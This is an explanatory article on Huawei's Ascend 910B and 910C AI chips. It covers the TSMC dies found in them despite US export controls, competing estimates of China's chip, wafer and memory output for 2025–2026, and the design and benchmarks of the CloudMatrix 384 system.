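# Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C and the debate over China's AI chip output, 2024–2025

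## The chips, the export controls and the TSMC dies found inside them

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designed the Ascend 910B and 910C, which are AI accelerators, or processors that train and run large AI models. In 2024 and 2025 they were the main Chinese alternative to the chips of the American company Nvidia, whose best products US export rules keep out of China. Analysts and officials who wanted to know how well those rules were working therefore tried to estimate how many Ascends China could make.

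The debate over China's AI chip output depended on where the Ascend chips were made, since Huawei designed them but relied on other companies to manufacture them. Ascends with Chinese-made silicon were evidence of what Chinese factories could do, while those with foreign-made silicon were evidence of a gap in the export controls. In the second case, the supply would run out some time after the gap was closed.

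### How an Ascend is made

Chips are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 mm across. A factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, then cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies. The 910B's compute die is very large, about 666 mm² according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. Roughly 80 fit on a wafer, by the estimate in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

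Not all 80 dies will work. Yield is the share that work well enough to sell, and it falls quickly with size because defects land at random and a bigger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that yields 80% for small dies yields 64% for dies twice as big. CSIS compares two chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, or maker of chips to other firms' designs. When Nvidia moved its large processors to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, about 41.5% of the dies were free of defects. Apple's much smaller A12 phone processor, at a similar defect rate, yielded above 90%.

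"7-nanometre" (7 nm) refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. China's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), has made 7 nm chips in Shanghai since July 2021 without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns with very short-wavelength light. No Chinese company makes EUV machines, and export controls have kept foreign ones out of the country. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which must expose the finest layers several times, and each extra step can introduce defects. This method can work at 7 nm. TSMC's early 7 nm process did not use EUV either, and SMIC copied it, according to *Surprise*, an article from the German technology outlet heise online.

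The compute die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. A packaging plant joins the die and the memory into one unit. The 910C is made largely by packaging two 910B compute dies with HBM, so anyone with a stock of 910B dies already has its main components.

### The controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. Suppliers then needed a licence to send Huawei goods covered by US export rules. This requirement mostly didn't apply to chips that TSMC made in Taiwan until 2020, when BIS extended its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so the extended rule applied to their chips, and TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020.

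In October 2022 BIS extended its controls beyond individual companies. It restricted sales to any buyer in China of AI chips above set thresholds of processing power and interconnect speed, as well as the equipment that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower interconnects that fell outside the rule, and BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023 to cover them. In December 2024 it added HBM to the controls. From October 2022, Huawei still needed a licence to buy a TSMC-made Ascend die, and any other Chinese company also needed one if the chip exceeded the thresholds.

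### The 910B and the trail to Sophgo

Until October 2024 most observers thought SMIC made the 910B, but the units that specialists later opened contained TSMC dies. Tom's Hardware had compared photographs of the 910B's die, published by a chip analyst who posts as Kurnalsalts, with photographs of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made before the cut-off. The older die had 32 processing cores on 456 mm², while the 910B had 25 cores on an area 46% larger. A less dense manufacturing process would explain the difference, and SMIC's was the obvious candidate, but the photographs showed only the layout of the circuits, not which company had made them.

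The first public sign that TSMC might have made chips for Huawei came on 18 October 2024, when *TSMC says it will ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’* (Lim, 2024) covered a reported Commerce Department inquiry into the question. Days later, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* disclosed a private analysis by TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for paying clients. TechInsights had bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, ground down its processor and found that TSMC had made the die. The firm already knew what SMIC's 7 nm work looked like because it had traced a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, to SMIC.

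heise online set out three possible explanations. Huawei might have been using up chips it had stored before the 2020 cut-off. TSMC might still have been supplying it, directly or through another company. Or SMIC might have learned to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. The stockpile theory was not silly, since Huawei had released a laptop in late 2023 with a TSMC processor from 2020.

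TSMC told Bloomberg that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, that it had itself contacted the Commerce Department about the matter, and that it knew of no investigation into its conduct. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". Huawei had held no launch event for the chip, but the Chinese company Iflytek had unveiled a server containing it in August 2023, and the research firm TrendForce reported that Baidu had ordered more than 1,000 of the chips that year.

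Both denials could be literally true if an intermediary was involved, and evidence of one soon emerged. TSMC had halted shipments to a customer that month after its chips reached Huawei, according to a Taiwanese official cited in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. A die that TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

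According to heise online, no front company could order a chip without TSMC recognising it, unless the 910B differed enough from the old 910 to pass as a new design. The 910B did have a larger die and changed cores, which had misled outside observers and may also have made its relation to the 910 harder for TSMC to spot. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that the design was for AI applications and that TSMC should therefore not have made the chip for a company based in China, especially given the risk that it could be diverted to a restricted firm such as Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* also argued that a die with tens of billions of transistors, expensive to develop, should have raised alarms when a little-known firm ordered it.

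TSMC said in its annual report for 2025 that a foundry has limited knowledge of where its chips end up and may be unable to check the performance figures behind the export controls itself. This fairly describes a weakness in the rules, but it is a less convincing excuse for this order, given the size and purpose of the die.

To close the gap, BIS ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping to China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries to presume that a chip made at 16 nm or finer is a restricted AI chip unless it meets one of several vetting conditions. The rule's basis later became uncertain. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July 2026 letter that it relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce (Senate Banking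 Committee, 2026). A front company in Singapore or Malaysia might therefore be able to repeat what Sophgo did. In November 2026 BIS issued a further rule that bars foundries from relying on a customer's stated specifications, and TSMC reportedly paused shipments to some Chinese designers (Morales, 2026).

### The 910C

TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that it had obtained a 910C and finished its initial analyses, but it did not name the chip's manufacturer. On 3 October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC had made the compute dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, made by Samsung in one sample and by SK Hynix in another.

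According to Bloomberg, TSMC did not dispute that the die was its own. It said the 910C appeared to be made with the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die", and that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. This suggests that Huawei used old stock rather than dies from a second, continuing leak, although TSMC has an interest in saying so. SK Hynix said it had ended all dealings with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business relationship with restricted companies. Neither statement rules out a sale through a distributor, and it remains unclear how and when Huawei got the memory. China was in the middle of a week-long national holiday, and Huawei did not respond.

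Six days after the article appeared, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity list, which bars the firm from doing business with Chinese organisations and individuals, as Bloomberg's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reported. The same announcement covered other companies, including drone suppliers, so the 910C findings may not have been the only cause. The listing will make it harder for TechInsights to obtain new samples.

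### How many dies TSMC made

There are two main counts of this stock of TSMC dies, often called Huawei's die bank. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B compute dies and that Huawei held all of them. A month later, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an article from the semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis, put the number at 2.9 million, from about $500 million of wafers bought through Sophgo. Reuters published Heim's figure of nearly 3 million between those two counts.

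The two estimates do not conflict, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum. Either is enough for roughly a million 910Cs, before packaging losses. The higher estimate is more specific and has become the standard figure, but repetition has made it look better supported than it is. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to BIS in August 2026 about "millions" of diverted dies and $500 million of wafers, and the letter's footnotes trace back to Patel and colleagues. Neither TSMC nor the US government has published its own count.

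The SemiAnalysis numbers are at least consistent with each other. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would require at least about 36,000 wafers, and more to allow for defective dies. At a total of $500 million, each wafer would cost at most about $14,000, and each die about $170.

### The fine that may not exist

The public record does not support the many accounts that say the United States fined TSMC $1 billion. In April 2025 Reuters' sources said only that a penalty of $1 billion or more was possible, and Reuters noted that the government had taken no public action. Eight days later Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", which they called only twice what it had profited. By October the technology site Notebookcheck was reporting that the fine had already been imposed.

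The $1 billion figure almost certainly comes from the legal maximum penalty, which is twice the value of the offending transactions. Huawei's intermediary paid TSMC $500 million for the wafers, so the calculation uses TSMC's revenue, not its profit. BIS does not always impose the maximum. Seagate, which makes disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, according to Reuters. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, did pay the maximum in February 2026, when it was charged $252 million for about $126 million of unlawful shipments to SMIC.

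The TSMC case was probably still open in late 2026. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a law firm's notice, ranked that penalty as the second-highest in BIS history. The highest was Seagate's $300 million, so BIS had not fined TSMC $1 billion by then. TSMC's 2025 annual report mentions no penalty either, only that the company told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted party, and has cooperated with them since. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty", and no settlement appears to have become public since.

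### What opening a chip can prove

A teardown provides strong evidence about the chip examined, but it cannot show how many other chips with the same name contain the same parts. Each foundry's process leaves its own pattern of dimensions, layers and materials, which a laboratory can compare with chips of known origin. The version of the die and the generation of memory beside it also indicate roughly when the parts were made.

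Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs and that "every single one used TSMC dies", but they did not say how many chips that was. If a quarter of all Ascends had SMIC dies, five chips picked at random would all have TSMC dies about 24% of the time (0.75 to the fifth power), and ten chips would about 6% of the time. If half of all Ascends had SMIC dies, five chips would all have TSMC dies only about 3% of the time. Finding TSMC dies in every one of a handful of chips is therefore decent evidence that most Ascends had them, but poor evidence that all did.

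Even this is generous, because nobody picked the samples at random. They were the units that outsiders could get hold of, perhaps from a few early batches, and a company with a large stock of foreign dies may well use those first. The claim about the 910C is also hard to check, since it dates from April 2025 and TechInsights announced no 910C analysis until August. The more careful wording in the same passage fits the evidence: the "vast majority" of both chips had TSMC dies, and SMIC was able to make them. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, went further in a December press release, *Moolenaar* (2025), writing that the evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". That is true of the samples but doubtful for the whole product line.

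The natural test would be a teardown of an Ascend with an SMIC die, but none seems to have been published. Teardowns can identify Chinese-made parts as well as foreign ones. In December 2025 TechInsights identified SMIC's newest process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025), and SemiAnalysis later opened a Kirin 9030 Pro in its own laboratory. But these are phone processors, with much smaller dies. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that N+3 would yield too poorly to be viable for data-centre chips.

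The design of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, offers some indirect evidence. It has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with two of about 665 mm² in the 910C. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield, since it expects the 950 to depend much more heavily on SMIC. The best evidence that SMIC made any 910Bs comes from industry sources who told CSIS how many good dies SMIC was getting from each wafer.

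## How many Ascend chips could be made: wafers, yields and memory

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend output ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. Estimates of Huawei's capacity reportedly influenced the later US decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). Some of the gap between the output estimates was real disagreement, but people were also counting different things, and a chip with one die counted the same as a chip with two.

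### The estimates for 2025

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the lowest figure. He told a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He added that the United States should not take comfort from this, since China was catching up quickly. It is unclear from his wording whether he was counting chips built from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies.

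Other figures were higher. In February the Financial Times had reported a Huawei plan for 400,000 chips, three quarters of them 910Bs, a report that Tsai and Li summarised for the Taiwanese trade outlet DIGITIMES. In May an analyst at Mizuho Securities predicted shipments of 700,000 across the 910 family, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). In September, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs, from TSMC and SMIC dies combined. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated 2025 output at 800,000.

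Bloomberg's sources described a different mix of chips. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei to Double Output of AI Chip as Nvidia Wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. The same report put the 2025 total for all Ascend chips at no more than 1 million dies, including inventory, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*.

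Converting everything to dies makes the estimates easier to compare.

| Estimate for 2025 | Date | Chips | Dies in those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, BIS | June 2025 | At most 200,000, type not given | At most 0.2–0.4 million |
| Financial Times | February 2025 | 100,000 910C and 300,000 910B (plan) | 0.5 million |
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 of all 910 types | 0.7–1.4 million |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | About 300,000 910C, plus other types | At most 1 million |
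| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 653,000 910C and 152,000 others | About 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000, mostly 910C | About 1.4 million |

If Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs used 600,000 dies, the remaining 400,000 could have gone into single-die 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 chips. That is close to the SemiAnalysis total but includes less than half as many 910Cs. The two estimates therefore imply very different amounts of computing power, even though both total 700,000 to 800,000 chips.

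### From wafer to finished chip

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 106 dies of 665 mm² if none were lost at the round edge. A common approximation for the loss is πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. This comes to 26 dies, which leaves the 80 that CSIS estimated.

CSIS, citing an unnamed source, reported that about 20% of these Ascend dies were fully functional. That gives 16 good dies per wafer, enough for eight 910Cs, which use two dies each. About a quarter of the 910Cs are then ruined in packaging, leaving six finished chips per wafer. At that rate, making 200,000 910Cs a year would take about 33,000 wafers, or 2,800 a month.

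Other reports put the yield higher. Mizuho estimated about 30%, and the Financial Times reported nearly 40%, enough to make the Ascend line profitable for the first time. The table shows how the yield affects chip output, assuming packaging losses of 25% and SMIC capacity of 45,000 advanced wafers a month, the level Patel and colleagues expected by the end of 2025.

| Die yield | Finished 910Cs per wafer | Wafers a month for 200,000 910Cs | Wafers a month for 653,000 910Cs |
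|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 2,800 (6% of capacity) | 9,100 (20%) |
| 30% | 9 | 1,900 (4%) | 6,000 (13%) |
| 40% | 12 | 1,400 (3%) | 4,500 (10%) |

CSIS's industry sources rejected the 40% figure. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have included dies that worked with reduced performance, for which Huawei had few customers. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) cites a Reuters report of yields of 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B. The two chips use the same compute die, so these can't both be yields of fully working dies. A similar mix-up might explain the Reuters figures.

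The yields of SMIC's phone processors provide a rough check on estimates for the Ascend. CSIS put the phone chips' yield at 50–70%, and Epoch AI gives the area of one, the Kirin 9020, as 137 mm². An Ascend die is 4.9 times as large, so in the simple defect model its yield is the phone chip's yield raised to the power 4.9. A phone yield of 70% implies about 18% for the Ascend, close to the CSIS figure, and 60% implies only 8%. For the Ascend to reach 40%, phone chips would have to yield about 83%. The model somewhat underestimates AI chip yields, because designers can include spare cores and switch off faulty ones. Even so, 20% looks more believable than 40% for early 2025.

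Even at a 20% yield, SMIC had enough wafers to make far more than 200,000 910Cs a year. The capacity figure of 45,000 wafers a month is for the end of the year, and CSIS put 7 nm capacity at only 20,000 early in 2025, but the 2,800 needed for 200,000 chips is just 14% of that. SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, after taking over American tools that other Chinese companies had stockpiled. If it used all 50,000 for Ascends, it could make about 300,000 finished 910Cs a month at the same yields.

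SMIC was unlikely to do this because Huawei also needed chips for phones, laptops and telecommunications equipment. By the same approximation, a wafer holds about 460 dies the size of the Kirin 9020. At a 60% yield, that is about 275 phone processors, compared with six 910Cs. Patel and colleagues also thought that SMIC gave Ascends a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense.

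Their claim that SMIC could produce "millions of Ascend die per month" from at most 20,000 wafers a month is impossible as written. At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million dies before any are lost to defects. A 20% yield leaves 320,000 good dies, and a 40% yield leaves 640,000. They probably meant millions per year, since those yields give 3.8 million and 7.7 million dies a year. Their other claim, that all of SMIC's advanced capacity could make tens of millions of dies a year, is possible at these yields.

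### Kessler's figure and the die bank

Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips is compatible with the higher totals if it excludes chips made with TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast another 805,000 for 2025. Together these chips needed about 2.4 million dies, allowing for 910Cs lost in packaging. SemiAnalysis also counted 2.9 million dies supplied by TSMC. Huawei could therefore have built all of these chips without SMIC, and SMIC's contribution could have been well under 200,000 chips.

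But Kessler may not have meant this, because he went on to say that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China, which sounds like he was describing everything Huawei could deliver. This reading also leaves a disagreement about SMIC's own output. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, although many of the dies would have no memory to go with them. That is about 2.5 million good dies, or 13,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield. This forecast is also hard to reconcile with their statement that Huawei's total for the year would have been 1.175 million chips if memory had been plentiful.

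Huawei's sales figures suggest that 200,000 was too low for all finished Ascends. Its AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). If Huawei sold 200,000 chips, that is $37,500 each, close to the $40,000 or so that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. If it sold the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast, that is about $9,300 each, less than half of what Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's newer 950DT. Either the forecast was too high or Huawei kept many of the chips for itself. This is a rough check because the revenue may also include servers and networking, but it fits a number between 200,000 and 805,000 better than either figure.

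### Why memory became the limit

A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM and a 910B needs four, at 16 gigabytes (GB) a stack. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. About 7 million arrived between 2 December 2024, when the US announced the controls, and 31 December, the deadline for full compliance. Buyers had longer than that to prepare because, according to CSIS, the plan had leaked to the press in August.

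Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight each. Once those ran out, Huawei would depend mainly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of memory chips, which was only starting to produce HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 910Cs, though they put the figure at up to 300,000. They therefore forecast that Ascend output would fall from 805,000 in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 if no more foreign HBM reached China. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

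The forecast assumed that the foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025, but the Ascends it counted for 2024 and 2025 contain only about 7.9 million stacks. Failed packages and other Chinese chip designers would have had to use up the remaining 5 million, nearly 40% of the stockpile.

Epoch AI started from the same 13 million stacks but reached a different answer. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of them, or 10.4 million, and that 80% of chips survived packaging. By its production figures, Huawei had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

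### The outcome in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, five times the SemiAnalysis forecast. Half are 950PRs, a new model that probably uses a cheaper, slower kind of memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, which use the leftover stockpile and foreign HBM smuggled in during 2025. The remaining 320,000 are 950DTs, which need new HBM. Of these, 240,000 use Chinese-made memory and 80,000 use smuggled memory.

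Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, the first stage of running a language model, in which the chip processes the user's whole prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data, so the 950PR can work with half the memory bandwidth of a 910C. In the second stage, decode, the chip produces the answer piece by piece and has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Huawei kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

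Patel and colleagues were therefore about right on Chinese HBM but far too low on the total number of chips. Their forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, although each 950DT in Epoch AI's figure has 96 GB of memory, compared with 128 GB for a 910C. They had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models on a large scale, and they did not foresee a chip designed for only part of that work. Even without smuggling, Epoch AI's total would be about 1.27 million, still far above their forecast.

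Huawei has published no production count, so this comparison is between two estimates. Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis, and it inferred the 950PR's memory type partly from a purported photograph. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but that figure is also not a count of actual shipments. Even if the true number were half of Epoch AI's total, the forecast of a collapse to 300,000 would still be wrong.

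The new chips also need fewer wafers. About 143 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer, and a process that yields 20% at 665 mm² would yield about 38% at 400 mm². With the same packaging losses, a wafer would produce 20 finished chips instead of 6. The gain may be smaller, because SMIC makes the 950's dies on a newer process that could have more defects.

Computing power recovered less than chip numbers did. By paper specification, the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, under 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents it estimates for Nvidia in 2026. A 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5, so the number of chips nearly doubled while their total computing power rose by roughly half. The gap with Nvidia is probably wider in use because Huawei's software is less mature. CSIS reported DeepSeek's finding that a 910C delivered about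 60% of an H100's performance when running models and was unattractive for training them.

Huawei's statements in the autumn of 2026 are consistent with a company that was producing more but still could not meet demand. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), said that supply fell far short of what Chinese customers wanted and urged suppliers to produce more, faster, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The 910C had already sold out in China by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026).

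Huawei also said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" built from 910Cs. If each has the standard 384 chips, that is at least 384,000 910Cs. This is the closest Huawei has come to giving a production count, but it includes all deployments up to that date, so we can't use it to tell whether Bloomberg's figure for 2025 or the SemiAnalysis one is right.

Xu's best-known claim, that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, is weaker evidence of high output. He based it on the data Huawei could collect and gave no market shares. Nvidia was also selling very little in China. According to Huxiu, its licensed H200 shipments there brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Huawei could have overtaken Nvidia in China with far fewer than 1.5 million chips a year.

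Huxiu reported that quoted prices for the 950DT had risen 20–50% in two months, mainly because HBM had become more expensive. But memory may not have been the only limit. Yu Chengdong, another senior Huawei executive, said China's advanced chip factories could not meet the demand for phone and AI chips at the same time. This counts against the SemiAnalysis view that SMIC would no longer be a bottleneck. Xu expected the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029, and possibly later in China, according to Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026).

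## The CloudMatrix 384 system and its part in the H200 decision

A single 910C is much weaker than Nvidia's current chips, and Huawei made up for this by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the chips closely enough for software to use them almost as one machine. On paper, the system has more computing power than the GB200 NVL72, the Nvidia system analysts usually compare it with. White House officials reportedly had this comparison in mind when they decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

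### How 384 chips work together

A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that share it must constantly exchange intermediate results. The group of chips joined by a system's fastest network is called its scale-up domain. In Nvidia's NVL72, the domain is 72 chips in one rack. Each can send 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to the others but only 100 GB/s to chips outside the rack, according to Epoch AI. A 910C in a CloudMatrix can send 400 GB/s to the other 383. Nvidia's network is therefore faster for a job that fits on 72 chips, while Huawei's is faster for traffic that has to travel between more chips than that.

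Engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow described the hardware in June 2025 in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Twelve racks hold 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Each switch chip has 16 links to a second tier of switches, which fill four more racks. Every second-tier switch chip has 48 ports, one for each server, so the 48 servers and their 384 Ascend chips use every port. All 384 can transmit at full speed at the same time. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the extra delay is under a microsecond.

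The system needs optical links because it is spread over 16 racks. Plain copper cables carry signals this fast for only about a metre. Optical fibre reaches much further, but it needs a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 transceivers in a CloudMatrix, most of them serving the scale-up network. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme* gives 2,688 optical links between the servers and the switch racks, which would need 5,376 transceivers, or 14 per chip. The remaining 1,536 would belong to the slower network that connects one CloudMatrix to others.

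Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis described the system as "0% Copper", while Epoch AI wrote that it has copper within racks and optics between them. Zuo and colleagues name neither material, but the layout they describe mostly resolves the disagreement. The eight chips in each server connect to its seven switches through the server's circuit board, where the wiring is almost certainly copper. Every scale-up link that leaves the server runs to one of the four switch racks, so even two servers in the same rack communicate through a different rack. SemiAnalysis's description is therefore correct for the cables, while Epoch AI's claim of copper within racks holds only for the wiring inside each server.

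Optical transceivers use more power and fail more often than copper cables. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues. *UB-Mesh*, a 2025 paper by Liao, Liu and colleagues at Huawei, proposes a later network that would need 93% fewer optical modules than a conventional design of the same size. It notes that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would suffer a failure at least every 30 minutes even if each link lasted five years on average. On the same assumption, the 2,688 optical links in a CloudMatrix would produce about one failure every 16 hours.

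### One system against another

Patel and colleagues put the CloudMatrix at 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) and the NVL72 at 180. The first column of the table gives their ratios for whole systems. Dividing by the number of chips and by the power consumed gives the other two columns.

| CloudMatrix 384 relative to GB200 NVL72 | Whole system | Per chip | Per watt |
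|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips (384 and 72) | 5.3 | – | – |
| Computing power (300 and 180 petaflops) | 1.7 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Power consumption | 4.1 | 0.77 | – |

The Tom's Hardware headline *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* is accurate when one CloudMatrix is compared with one NVL72. But each 910C delivers about 0.78 petaflops, while each Blackwell chip in an NVL72 delivers 2.5. At that rate, 384 Blackwell chips would deliver 960 petaflops, more than three times as much as a CloudMatrix. One CloudMatrix uses enough electricity to run four NVL72s, which would deliver 720 petaflops in total.

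These figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, which favors Huawei in the comparison. Blackwell chips also have hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, which the 910C lacks, so the gap per chip is wider for models that tolerate the lower precision.

CloudMatrix's power consumption matters less in China than it would in the United States. Patel and colleagues argued that China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity, having added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. If they are right, performance per chip matters most, and CloudMatrix does worst on that measure. Linking the chips makes them more useful for large models but does not increase China's supply. Each system uses 384 910Cs, which contain 768 compute dies and 3,072 stacks of scarce HBM.

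*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey with co-authors from Huawei, estimated that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take about 23,400 910Cs, 18,500 Nvidia H100s or 8,100 of Nvidia's B200s, a Blackwell chip. The estimate assumes that every chip reaches the same share of its theoretical peak, which favors Huawei given the state of its software.

### Running models on CloudMatrix

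The best evidence of real performance comes from Huawei's own tests. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain 256 specialised sub-networks called experts. Each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only eight of them. This design suits a large scale-up domain because the experts can sit on different chips, as long as tokens can move between them quickly. The engineers used 96 chips to read prompts (prefill) and 160 to write answers (decode). The decode chips contain 320 dies, each of which held one expert.

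They compared their results with figures that others had published for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, the version of it made for China.

| Tokens per second per chip, DeepSeek-R1 | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| 910C, Huawei's test | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang (open-source serving software) | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's performance profile | 7,839 | 2,325 |

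The 910C therefore managed about 90% of the H100's speed in both stages, much better than the 60% that DeepSeek had found earlier, according to CSIS. The paper's abstract gives a higher prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second, but this projection assumes that the work divides perfectly among the experts. The H100 reaches 7,417 on the same assumption. Huawei's claim to beat Nvidia rests on a different measure, tokens per second divided by the chip's theoretical peak. The 910C did about 18% better than the H100 in prefill by that measure, which means that Huawei's engineers made good use of a weaker chip.

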